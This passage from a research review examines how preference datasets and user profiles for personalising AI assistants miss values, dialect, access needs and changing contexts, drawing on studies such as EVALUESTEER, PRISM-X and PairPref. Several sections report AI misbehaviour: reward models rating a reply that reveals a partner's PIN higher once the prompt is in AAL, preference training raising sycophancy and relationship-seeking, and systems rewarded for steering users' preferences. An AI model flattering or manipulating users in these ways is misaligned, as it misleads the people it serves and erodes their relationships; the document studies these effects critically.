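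A different weakness of the human evaluation is that evaluators judged which reply was typical of their country, which may not be the reply they wanted. One Japanese evaluator wrote that society there emphasises harmony but that they personally cared more about individual expression. Agarwal and colleagues chose this question because their evaluators were mostly young men in India and Brazil, whose own views would be a poor guide to the nation's. They also asked which reply better matched each evaluator's own values, but left the results out of the paper. Those answers are more relevant to a preference dataset, even from a small sample.

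Training one model per country also pools 100 people who disagree with one another, which causes the same problem as pooling experts and beginners. PLURAL keeps each respondent's answers and demographics, so a developer could instead train a model that takes both into account.

### Style and neutrality

A values survey can't show whether someone likes short answers or a warm tone. The obvious solution is to combine data on values with data on style, as Ghate and colleagues do in EVALUESTEER, although they note that each added dimension with two options doubles the number of combinations to test. Inferring style from values works poorly. When Wang, Ren and colleagues had simulated people debate one another, AI judges gave them 84 to 92 points out of 100 for expressing the right values but only 47 to 50 for sounding like the right person.

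Neutrality is harder to add. Under PLURAL's instructions, the writer must "take sides", so both replies in a pair argue for something, and the data can't represent the many PRISM participants who wanted an AI without opinions. A balanced third reply would give these people something to choose, but none of the survey's questions can be used to infer who would choose it.

The preferred reply argues for the respondent's view even if the respondent said that bribery is justifiable or that men have more right to a job than women. Agarwal and colleagues deliberately kept these cases and left developers to decide how to handle them. Training barely changed the models' scores on gender egalitarianism, perhaps because earlier safety training limited its effect.

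### Leaving out religious practice

Agarwal and colleagues dropped attendance at religious services because it is not an opinion about how others should live. But someone who goes to the mosque every Friday may want a work schedule or travel plan that allows for it. The filter also removes belief in God, which counts as primitive, so it cuts some of the data on religion, a subject most preference taxonomies already lack. Some information about religion probably remains, because the World Values Survey asks how important religion is in people's lives, alongside family, friends and work.

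The filter is not entirely consistent either. In the survey's questions about political action, people report whether they have done something, might do it or would never do it. The strike example probably comes from these questions, which would mean that a question about behaviour stayed in. Researchers could restore the dropped answers by adding them to the respondent's description, next to age and education, instead of treating them as opinions.

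### Do people act on the values they report?

According to *Explorations in Reported Moral Behaviors, Values, and Moral Emotions in Four Countries*, people's reported values match their own accounts of their behaviour better than they match their actual behaviour or other people's accounts of it, because people want to appear consistent. This would weaken any dataset that infers people's choices from their survey answers.

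Other studies find a closer link between values and behaviour. *Do 'good values' lead to 'good' health-behaviours?* describes work by Bardi and Schwartz with undergraduates, where valuing tradition or pleasure correlated above 0.62 with a combined measure of matching behaviours. The link remained strong when partners or peers rated the behaviour instead. In *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China*, 11 of Schwartz's 19 values correlated more strongly with the behaviours they should predict than with those assigned to any other value. However, combined measures average out the circumstances of individual occasions, while a triplet concerns only one occasion.

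When people act against their values, those values may still be a better guide than their actions to what they want from an AI. A smoker who cares about health probably wants advice on quitting, even if they keep smoking.

Models can also select actions that don't match their stated values, which matters when they generate preference data. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) compared models' stated values with the actions they selected in 132 combinations of country and topic. Agreement was 0.56 for the best model, GPT-4o mini, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Lakerveld (2026), in the bachelor's thesis *Exploring the value-action gap*, gave newer open models personas made from ten survey-based values. For one Qwen model, the average distance between stated values and selected actions fell from 0.64 to 0.38 with moderate personas. It fell only to 0.56 with personas whose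 values pointed in different directions, such as a believer in God who supports legal abortion. These personas widened the gap for another model.

Many real people hold mixed values like these. PLURAL's writers see only one group of questions at a time, which avoids part of the difficulty. But it also means they can't deliberately write scenarios in which answers from different groups conflict, such as one where a devout woman must decide whether to drive a friend to an abortion clinic.

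## What do both the lists and the surveys leave out?

Values surveys can add entries on religion, authority and family to a preference taxonomy, but their questions are mostly about how people want to live with one another. They reveal little about how people want to live with an AI, or about the dialect, access needs and circumstances that affect whether a reply suits them. Most preference taxonomies leave these out too. New entries would fill some of the gaps, but others would remain because a taxonomy gives each user a single position on each dimension.

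### Control and connection

Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, surveyed 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. Each participant read about one of six imagined systems, such as an AI that manages a home or checks an assembly line. They rated how important it was for people to control the system and to feel connected with it, then chose between paired descriptions of an ideal AI.

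| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control, from 1 to 5 | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection, from 1 to 5 | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Want an AI with feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Want an AI that also needs care from people | 17% | 31% | 59% |

The Chinese participants rated control almost as highly as connection, so a taxonomy would need a separate entry for each rather than a single scale from one to the other. Cultural group accounted for 17% of the variation in ratings of connection and 5% in ratings of control, so most of the variation was within groups. The Chinese participants were also younger and more often men, though the differences remained after Ge and colleagues controlled for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. More seriously, none of the participants used an AI, and people may want something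 different from a chatbot than from an imagined factory system.

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 2,400 people in six countries talked to a chatbot. The most humanlike version had a name, used emojis, varied its response speed and asked warm follow-up questions. Across the whole sample, people trusted this version no more than the least humanlike one in a game where they entrusted points to the chatbot. Humanlike design raised the trust people reported in Brazil, but in Japan a version with the humanlike appearance and without the added warmth lowered it.

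The Japanese result is hard to explain with a simple theory of culture, because Ge and colleagues use Japan as an example of a place where people feel connected with objects. The national results are exploratory, since only about 100 people in each country saw each version. *CompanionSim* (2026) found no significant differences between four countries in how people reacted to companion-like behaviour, although their baseline ratings differed.

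Entries for control and connection would be easy to add, and asking users about them directly would be safer than guessing from nationality. One list, based on conversations with 1,000 simulated personas, already covers how much control the user keeps. But the usual method of comparing two single replies is a poor way to collect these preferences, because control matters most when an AI acts without asking, and a sense of connection may take weeks to develop. The data would need to include comparisons of whole tasks or long series of conversations.

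### Dialect and forms of address

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. They took 1,843 prompts from a standard benchmark, each with a better and a worse reply, and used fixed rules to translate the prompts and replies into AAL. All 17 models picked the better reply less often in AAL, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

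Small changes in grammar could reverse a model's judgement about safety. For the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model scored a refusal above a reply that supplied a PIN. Translating the prompt into African American Language (AAL) dropped the "is", and the model then scored the reply with the PIN higher. All the models also scored replies in mainstream English above replies in AAL, even when the prompt was in AAL.

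The translations may exaggerate the bias. AAL-speaking linguistics students rated output from one of the translation tools only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the models may partly have been penalising awkward text. On 2,365 pairs of texts by human writers and translators, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored AAL higher and two showed no clear difference. But those texts were mostly social media posts with no prompt, so they are a weak test of how the models judge replies. Pairs of replies written by AAL speakers would be a better test.

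A "dialect" entry would solve only part of this problem. People who write in AAL need the model to understand them as well as it understands anyone else. Everyone wants to be understood, so the remedy is more AAL in the training data, which currently contains little. People may differ in which dialect they want the model to reply in, but a developer can't infer that preference from how they write. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less desirable, including in trustworthiness, than one that used standard English. A dialect entry would help with replies if users set it themselves.

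Politeness raises a similar difficulty, though the evidence is more argument than measurement. Gârbacea warns that models trained mainly on the preferences of English-speaking, Western annotators may seem awkward or inappropriate to other users. The Multifaceted Collection has two descriptions for formality, but a French speaker might want the formal *vous* from a bank's assistant and the familiar *tu* from a language tutor. English has no such choice, so researchers can't learn from English replies which form people prefer. They could look for this preference in the French, Italian and Hindi parts of Community Alignment, if the candidate responses differ in how they address the user.

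Directness is easier to list. *LikeBench* (2025), a test of whether users would like a model's replies, includes people who are always direct, always indirect, or direct only when giving criticism. But two people who ask for directness may disagree about when frankness becomes rude, just as PRISM participants meant different things by truth. Examples of replies each person finds acceptable would record that difference better than the word "direct" does.

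### Disability and access needs

Persona papers rarely mention disability, and research with disabled users covers some disabilities much better than others. Most of the disabled participants in the studies listed in the review *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026) are blind or have low vision. One study had 40 such participants, while another included three people who were deaf or hard of hearing. Cognitive accessibility, which includes how easy a text is to understand, received comparatively little attention. The review also covers website accessibility, which is only loosely related to what disabled people want from a chatbot's replies.

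Two benchmarks test models' replies, but neither measures what disabled people choose. *AccessEval* (2025) tested a prompt that lists assistive technologies such as text-to-speech apps. With the prompt, scores rose in eight of 12 comparisons for questions about speech impairments and in seven of 12 for hearing, while results for vision were more mixed. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more of 12 would rise about 19% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the prompt helps.

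*Who Gets Left Behind?* (2025) uses a prompt that asks for practical advice covering nine categories of disability where relevant. Such broad advice suits someone writing a public guide. But a blind person who asks how to cook safely needs advice for blind cooks, and a reply that also covers hearing, mobility and mental health could take much longer to read with a screen reader.

New entries would narrow this gap, especially if they named needs instead of diagnoses. "One step at a time" gives a model more guidance than "learning disability" does, and it doesn't require users to disclose a medical condition.

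However, a reward model would weigh such an entry against others as just another taste. Suppose a reply loses 2 points for containing a diagram made of text characters but gains 3 for a clearer explanation. It finishes 1 point ahead of a plain reply, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a 73% chance of being chosen. For a blind user whose screen reader turns the diagram into a string of symbols, the clearer explanation may be useless. Access needs should therefore rule out unusable replies before the reward model scores the rest.

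### One person in different situations

Suppose a user prefers brief replies by a gap of 2 when chatting and long replies by the same gap when fixing code. If the two kinds of conversation are equally common, a profile with one number for brevity will show zero, the same as for someone who doesn't care about length. The experts' and beginners' preferences nearly cancelled out in the same way, but here both preferences belong to one person, so recording who made each choice doesn't help.

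Some evidence from real users suggests that the task matters. In *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking* (Abukar, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), 26 people used three GPT-4.1 assistants with different styles. The table shows average ratings for trust and willingness to rely on the assistant.

| Task | Energetic style | Methodical style | Neutral style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a trip to Turkey | 5.62 | 5.03 | 4.50 |
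| Choosing a phone | 4.72 | 4.97 | 5.94 |
| Checking claims about a detox diet | 5.12 | 5.53 | 4.58 |

A different style ranked first in each task. Participants' comments suggest this was because follow-up questions helped people work out what they wanted from a holiday, but annoyed them when they wanted a quick recommendation for a phone. The difference between tasks was statistically significant, but each figure comes from only about nine people, mostly young men with a background in computing. Each participant also tried each task and each style only once, so the study can't show that any one person's preference reversed between tasks.

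Current models handle such reversals badly. For *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) wrote 1,227 pairs of situations in which the user's request and stored preference stay the same but the preference should guide only one of the two answers. They tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. When the models wrote their own answers, both answers suited their situations in only 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs. In 71% to 92% of pairs, the models followed the preference both times. They did better when they chose from four prepared replies, succeeding in up to 66.4% of pairs, so recognising a suitable reply seems easier than writing one.

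In one pair of situations, a user at a market asks which coffee to buy, and their stored preference is for hand-poured single-origin coffee. In the second situation, the user's wristband has just enough credit for coffee from a self-service urn. Claude Opus 5 advised skipping the urn and going to another shop later. This counted as a failure, though a real coffee enthusiast might well agree with the advice. Lu and colleagues also left out answers that offered one option for each possible situation, though some users would find those helpful. The low scores may therefore overstate how often users would be dissatisfied, but they show that models rarely set a stored preference aside.

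*BenchPreS* (2026) found a similar pattern with formal communication. Models that applied users' preferences more often when they were appropriate also applied them more often when they weren't. Training a model to follow preferences more or less often overall can't correct this, because the model has to decide case by case whether a preference is appropriate.

One remedy is to write the condition into the list. *LikeBench* has an entry for people who want short replies in casual conversation and long ones when discussing problems. This works for a few common conditions, but the list soon becomes too long to manage. *PairPref* has eight categories of situation, such as time pressure, physical state and who else is present. If a user could want either a short or a long reply in each, there would be 2⁸ = 256 patterns for length alone, without counting cases where two situations occur together.

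Other conditions are too personal for a general taxonomy to list in advance. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 756 conversation histories of simulated users. One of these users is a researcher who wants to emphasise classical methods when writing with Dr. Chen and computational methods when writing with Dr. Park.

The best of the ten models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, recovered 64.6% of what the user wanted, and 49.1% of what it inferred was correct. Its score on a measure combining the two figures rose from 55.8% to 76.3% when Kim and colleagues gave it only the past conversations that shared the current context. The ten models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are out of date. The improvement still suggests that, instead of relying on a fixed profile, a system could record what the user wanted and in what circumstances, then look up the cases that resemble the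 current one. Longer lists of the same form won't solve this problem, because the form is the obstacle.

### Preferences that change, and preferences that AI changes

Some changes in preference only require updating the user's profile. A beginner who wants every step explained may be an expert a year later. Most models tested in *CUPID* did better when a user had changed their mind than when the user wanted opposite things in different contexts. GPT-4o scored 48.4% on changes of mind and 38.3% on conflicts between contexts. Kim and colleagues explain that the models relied most on recent conversations, which works when a user has changed their mind but fails when the latest conversation was about a different context.

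People's reactions to an AI can also change with use, even if their general wishes stay the same. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues found that most participants still endorsed what they had written two years earlier. But in a trial described in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), people's ratings of a friendly AI changed within a month.

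In this trial, researchers assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version of a Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday. They had adjusted the model's internal activations to make some versions seek a relationship with the user and others avoid one. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, as people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging and the others more so.

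Most preference datasets record only early reactions like those in the first session. A developer who trained on them would overestimate how much people enjoy a relationship-seeking model after a few weeks. People with relationship-seeking versions also reported more sadness when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month, so they stayed attached to the model even as they liked it less. An entry for friendliness would have to specify whether it records enjoyment or attachment, and after how much use.

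An AI can also change what people want. For *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI. In two of their experiments, they then assigned each person a partner at random for a five-minute conversation. Only people who had chosen the AI rated its support as better than a human's. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it in future, even if they had originally asked for a human. Because partners were assigned at random, the conversation must have caused this shift. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations moved preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations were personal.

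This creates a problem for any system that learns from users' reactions. A model can earn higher ratings by giving better help or by making its users easier to please, and we can't tell which happened from the ratings alone. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) shows that training methods which assume fixed preferences can reward a model for influencing people in ways they may not want. It compares eight definitions of alignment that allow preferences to change. All of them either permit some unwanted influence or make the AI too cautious.

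Better records would help identify why someone's preferences changed. Wu and Bodhwani point out that observing the same people repeatedly can distinguish a change within one person from disagreement between people. A comparison group can then show whether the AI caused the change. Kirk and colleagues had a comparison group of 1,506 people who talked to the model once and returned a month later. But a list can't settle whether a developer should follow the preferences someone had before using an AI or the ones they have afterwards. That depends on whether the person accepts how the change came about.

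### People nobody asked

Gârbacea contrasts the few thousand people who supply preferences with the billions who use the resulting models in hundreds of languages. The lists already have entries, such as age, that cover some of the people left out, but these entries are of little use without data from those people.

Online recruitment excludes people who are offline, and studies can also exclude people who can't access the model being studied. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues planned to include China but dropped it because people there couldn't reach the model. Values surveys that send interviewers to people's homes can reach those who are offline, but a survey about family or religion won't show how someone who has never used a chatbot would want it to explain a medicine or a government form. Researchers could read candidate replies aloud to people who haven't used one and ask which is more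 useful.

The lists and surveys also leave out children. The British trial of relationship-seeking AI recruited only adults, although its introduction cites reports that as many as 70% of American teenagers use AI companions. Recruiting children would show what they prefer, but their preferences are not always a good guide to what an AI should do. A 12-year-old, for example, may prefer the reply that does their homework for them. A dataset about children would also need the judgement of parents or teachers, and a rule for cases where the adults disagree with the child.

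Even a perfectly representative sample would include too few speakers of small languages. Community Alignment has 3,603 annotators. If a language community made up one in every thousand people in the population sampled, a proportional sample of that size would include about four of its members. Four people can't show what the community disagrees about. Researchers would have to recruit many more members than a proportional sample would include and write prompts in the community's language.

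The hardest people to include are those who are affected by a reply but never see it. When a user asks how to handle a quarrel with a sister, only the user rates the advice. Even a personalised reward has no term for the sister, so her wishes can affect it only if the user mentions or cares about them. An entry such as "considerate of others" would record how generous the user wants to be, not what the sister wants.

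In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people discussed personal situations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI every other day for three weeks, while a control group used no AI. The sycophantic advice made dealing with other people seem harder and less rewarding. The participants' friends and relatives had no say in which replies counted as good. Developers could start by asking both people in a quarrel to judge the same advice, but they would still have to decide how much weight to give someone who isn't a customer.

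## Do longer lists make models fit people better?

Adding a dimension helps a model fit people better only if their preferences vary with it, there is enough data to show how, and the model applies it in the right conversations. An extra dimension can't worsen the best possible predictions, since a model could ignore it, but real models have limited data and often fail to ignore irrelevant dimensions.

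### One relevant fact among two hundred

Ghate and colleagues built EVALUESTEER to test whether reward models use the information in a user's profile. They took the World Values Survey answers of 18 real respondents with different mixes of values. They then crossed these with every combination of four style preferences: long or short, hard or easy to read, confident or tentative, and warm or cold. This gives 18 × 2⁴ = 288 profiles. For each profile, a model judges 24 conversations, each with four style contrasts and six pairings of replies:

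288 × 24 × 4 × 6 = 165,888 comparisons

In four of the six pairings, the replies express different values, and the correct reply is the one that matches the user's. In the other two, the replies take the same position and differ only in style.

A full profile contains about 200 statements about values and four about style. With the full profile, the best of six models picked the correct reply about 75% of the time, up from 42% with no profile. When Ghate and colleagues supplied only the statements relevant to the conversation, accuracy exceeded 99%. The full profile also included those statements, so the model lost about 25 points because it had to find them among the others. Recording a preference and giving it to a model therefore doesn't ensure that the model will use it.

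The 99% figure is high partly because GPT-4.1 had already screened the conversations in this easy setting. The benchmark shows how much a long profile lowers accuracy when the right answer is clear, but a short profile might not give 99% accuracy in ordinary conversations, where a user's values may not determine which reply is better.

When one reply matched the user's values and the other matched their preferred style, and the prompt didn't specify which mattered more, the models also chose the style match more often, by an average of 33 percentage points. The result was similar when the profile contained only four statements of each kind, so the large number of value statements doesn't explain it. EVALUESTEER counts these choices as errors, which is debatable because some users may care more about style. But only one of the six pairings sets style against values, so a model that got all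 of those wrong and everything else right would still score 83%.

Reasoning step by step raised GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy by 5 to 6 points where values mattered, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and a small Llama model didn't improve. In one conversation about religion, GPT-4.1 Mini first chose a reply that affirmed faith. When told to reason before choosing, it found the statement "God is not important in my life" and picked the other reply.

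Without a profile, all six models favoured replies that treated God as unimportant. A reward model's default values also depend on the language model it is built from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models and found that those built on Llama favoured agency (pursuing one's own goals), while those built on Gemma favoured communion (connection with others). If a profile omits a value, or the model overlooks it, the model falls back on a default like these.

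The six models in EVALUESTEER date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may search a long profile more reliably. But they would still have to judge when an entry applies, which even GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 did poorly in PairPref.

### Personal data compared with pooled data

EVALUESTEER's users are artificial combinations of values and styles. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues instead had 530 returning PRISM participants talk to four models without knowing which was which. The prompted model used either Llama 3.1 8B or a larger Llama, and the other three used Llama 3.1 8B. The personalised model had learned a short code for each participant, equivalent to ten words of input, from that person's ratings two years earlier. The pooled model had learned from the same ratings without information about who gave them.

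| Model | Information about the participant | First choice after one reply | Rating compared with the generic model, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | A code learned from their own ratings | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled | None | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | None | 22.0% | 0 |
| Prompted | A written description | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from training on a varied population. Adding personal data raised ratings by only another 1.5 points. Participants' hypothetical bids for a weekly subscription were 43 cents higher for the personalised model, and 33 cents higher for the pooled model, than for the generic one.

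The small gain may reflect how little data each person supplied, typically six conversations. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that the pooled model could have learned preferences tied to particular kinds of prompt. If people asked about the same subjects as before, that model would partly suit them even without information about who they were. Because the learned code isn't a list of named dimensions, this experiment tests the value of personal data in general rather than that of any one entry.

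The prompted model comes closest to using a list. Its average rating was 52 among participants whose version received only their demographics, and 59 among those whose version also received a summary of their past preferences. This difference is larger than the personalised model's lead over the generic model, although Kirk and colleagues call the differences between versions of the prompted model minimal. Adding the summary clearly helped, but it only brought the prompted model to about the generic model's level. The prompted model's first replies were also the shortest, which explains much of its poor result. Kirk and colleagues expect prompting to work better with stronger models and more carefully written prompts.

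Training on people's ratings also changed how the models behaved. On scales from 1 to 10, the two trained models scored higher than the other two by 0.50 points on sycophancy, 0.63 on relationship-seeking, and 0.46 on specificity. With length held constant, ratings were 2.25 points higher for each extra point of sycophancy, 1.11 higher for each point of relationship-seeking, and 4.88 higher for each point of specificity. At those rates, the increases in sycophancy and relationship-seeking together correspond to about 1.8 rating points, and the increase in specificity to about 2.2. These are correlations, but they suggest that part of the apparent improvement in fit is flattery and friendliness.

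### Can a model stand in for the user?

Researchers could test a new entry with little effort by adding it to a persona and having a language model choose replies as that person. Kirk and colleagues checked this method by having GPT-4o play each participant based on their demographics, written instructions and description of their values.

| Who ranked the four models | Matched the participant's first choice |
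|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the participant's conversations | 40.1% |
| The participant's own ratings | 68.8% |

The last row compares two judgements by the same person about the same conversations, so it shows how consistent people are. GPT-4o fell far short of that, although its aggregate rankings had a correlation of at least 0.98 with people's. It also strongly favoured whichever model came first in its input. After its own conversations, it ranked that model best 44.9% of the time and the last one 7.2% of the time, while people chose each position between 23% and 29% of the time.

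GPT-4o, simulating users from the participants' conversations, ranked the pooled model above the personalised one, whereas people ranked the personalised one higher. A new dimension will often make a difference about as small as the one between those two models, so simulated users are least reliable for the small differences that researchers would most need them to detect. Newer simulators may do better, since GPT-4o was already old when the study appeared and Kirk and colleagues used a simple prompt.

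### How much do traits and written values explain?

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of describing a person: demographics, a value profile and past ratings. A value profile is a list of the person's likely values, which Google's Gemini model generated from some of their ratings. The researchers then trained a smaller model to predict each person's other ratings from each kind of description. The table shows the share of ratings it predicted correctly in four of the six datasets.

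| What people judged | No description | All demographics | Value profile | Past ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US opinion questions | 52.0% | 61.0% | 60.3% | 62.3% |
| Whether comments are hateful or toxic | 70.5% | 70.7% | 74.8% | 76.3% |
| Whether chatbot conversations are toxic | 71.8% | 71.6% | 75.7% | 77.0% |
| Replies in PRISM | 56.6% | 58.6% | 60.4% | 58.0% |

Demographics helped a great deal with opinion questions but hardly at all with hateful comments or toxic conversations. The PRISM results have margins of error of about two points, so they can't show which description best predicts choices between replies.

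One relevant trait can be more useful than a long list. On the opinion questions, political ideology alone raised accuracy to 59.2%, and the other ten traits added less than two points. On hateful comments, how important religion is to a person alone gave 71.4% accuracy, slightly more than all 18 traits together. That difference may be due to chance, but we would expect it if the extra traits made the useful one harder to learn from. AlignX has no entry for either trait.

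Accuracy ignores how confident a prediction was, so Sorensen and colleagues also measured information:

information = loss without the description − loss with it

The loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer. Even past ratings reduced the loss by only 14% to 16% in the first three datasets. Better models might reduce it further, but some of the remaining loss probably comes from people's inconsistency, which no list can remove.

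The right length for a list depends on the task. Sorensen and colleagues sorted people into eight groups and gave everyone in a group the same value profile. For opinion questions and toxic conversations, this worked at least as well as giving each person their own profile. For hateful comments, the eight shared profiles kept 46% of the information in past ratings, compared with 76% for individual profiles.

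These results don't show that adding Schwartz's values to a taxonomy would help as much. Gemini wrote each profile from ratings on the same task, and some entries nearly restate those ratings. For example, "profanity tolerance" predicts who will object to a rude comment, but it's a weak guide to how someone thinks people should live.

### Differences between groups and within them

Demographic traits can have real effects without predicting individuals well. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's replies to prompts about gender. Each person rated five replies on five qualities, for a total of 27,375 ratings.

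Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants 44% more than White participants did. People aged 51 to 60 rated them 40.6% less helpful than those aged 18 to 30 did. The percentages come from a regression for ordered ratings, so they probably describe the odds of giving a higher rating, not differences in points.

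People within each group still disagreed widely. On toxicity, agreement beyond chance ranged from 0.33 out of 1 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. A model using only the information that a user is conservative would poorly predict what that user finds toxic.

Ali and colleagues then trained separate models on different groups' ratings. Models trained on liberal and White participants' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservative and Black participants' ratings, respectively. Training on women's ratings instead of men's reduced toxicity by 3.5 points. GPT-4o mini did the scoring, so these results show that the source of the ratings affected the models, but they don't show that any group preferred the model trained on its own ratings.

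How the researchers combined ratings had a larger effect. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 24.2 points, compared with 15.8 points when they kept only the majority view. Averaging the ratings did almost as well, at 22.9 points. Keeping every rating may have done better partly because it provides more training examples, but it doesn't require developers to learn anything more about the raters.

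### What longer lists cost

A demographic entry can encourage stereotyping, because a model may apply a group's average preference to everyone in it. Replacing demographics with values reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Sorensen and colleagues warn that several different values could explain the same ratings, and that a model may pick one arbitrarily. Someone who rates a joke about priests as offensive may be devout, or may dislike jokes about people's jobs.

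More entries also spread the data more thinly. If Community Alignment's 3,603 annotators were spread evenly over EVALUESTEER's 288 profiles, each profile would have 12 or 13 people. Adding religion with five categories would make 1,440 profiles, with two or three people each. Real people are not spread evenly, so many profiles would have nobody.

A model doesn't have to learn every combination of preferences separately. The personalised model in *PRISM-X* represents each person as a mixture of shared components, so one user's ratings help it learn about others. This works well if preferences simply add up, but less well if they interact. For example, a devout user might want a warm tone in advice about mourning but find it irritating everywhere else.

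A long profile can also look more precise than it is. Suppose a developer tests whether each of AlignX's 90 dimensions affects a user's choices, using the usual 5% threshold for significance. Even if none of them had any effect, about 90 × 0.05 = 4.5 would appear to matter. The developer could correct for the number of tests, but would then need far more data from each user than six conversations to detect the real effects.

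Models also can't adjust every quality separately. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite texts to change attributes such as reading difficulty, and found that other attributes changed too. Better prompts and further training helped to varying degrees, but the side effects remained a problem. A user who asks for simpler language may also get a shorter or more casual reply, even if the profile lists each quality separately.

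Privacy is a more serious drawback because adding the entries that the lists lack would increase the risk. A leaked preference for short answers does little harm, but a leaked record of someone's religion, sexuality or politics could endanger them in some countries. Leaving these entries out gives only partial protection because models can infer sensitive traits from seemingly harmless preferences, as Gârbacea points out. Ghate and colleagues recommend that systems get explicit permission to build a profile and let people inspect or delete it.

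### The case for richer profiles

Gârbacea argues that people who seem satisfied with a pooled model may not know how much better a personalised one would be, and that average satisfaction hides the people the pooled model serves badly. The small average gain in *PRISM-X* doesn't rule out large gains for some people. If personal data raised ratings by 14.6 points for one participant in ten and did nothing for the rest, the average gain would still be about 1.5 points. Testing for this would require enough conversations from each person to distinguish a lasting benefit from chance.

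Gârbacea responds to the shortage of data by arguing that models can adapt to a new user from a few examples, and cites gains of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised text. Those gains are not comparable with the ratings in *PRISM-X*, where people judged whole conversations. Gârbacea also sees unstable preferences as a reason to model them better, since a user's preferred level of detail may need to change with urgency, while their preferred tone can stay fixed for longer.

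Pooled models also have harmful social effects. Gârbacea cites research in which extensive use of language models led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. A developer who avoids personalisation so as not to influence people may still push them all towards the same view, or towards taking no position.

Gârbacea proposes limiting what users can change. They could change style, format and technical level freely, but topics that involve values would require safeguards, and factual accuracy and safety would stay the same for everyone. This would deal with some of the worst risks, such as a model repeating a user's false beliefs about vaccines. But the lists already include most of what users could change freely. Filling the largest gaps, which concern religion, sexual morality and authority, would require safeguards, so these gaps are also the hardest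 to fill responsibly.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people edit the values a model has inferred about them. People can choose their values to some extent, but not their age or birthplace, so a profile of values that someone has approved may be a fairer basis for treating them differently. Each user could then go through a long list and pick the few entries that matter to them. The model would have fewer irrelevant statements to search through, and people who don't want to disclose their religion could leave it blank. But a blank entry would be ambiguous, because the user might not care about religion or might care a great deal and prefer to keep it private.
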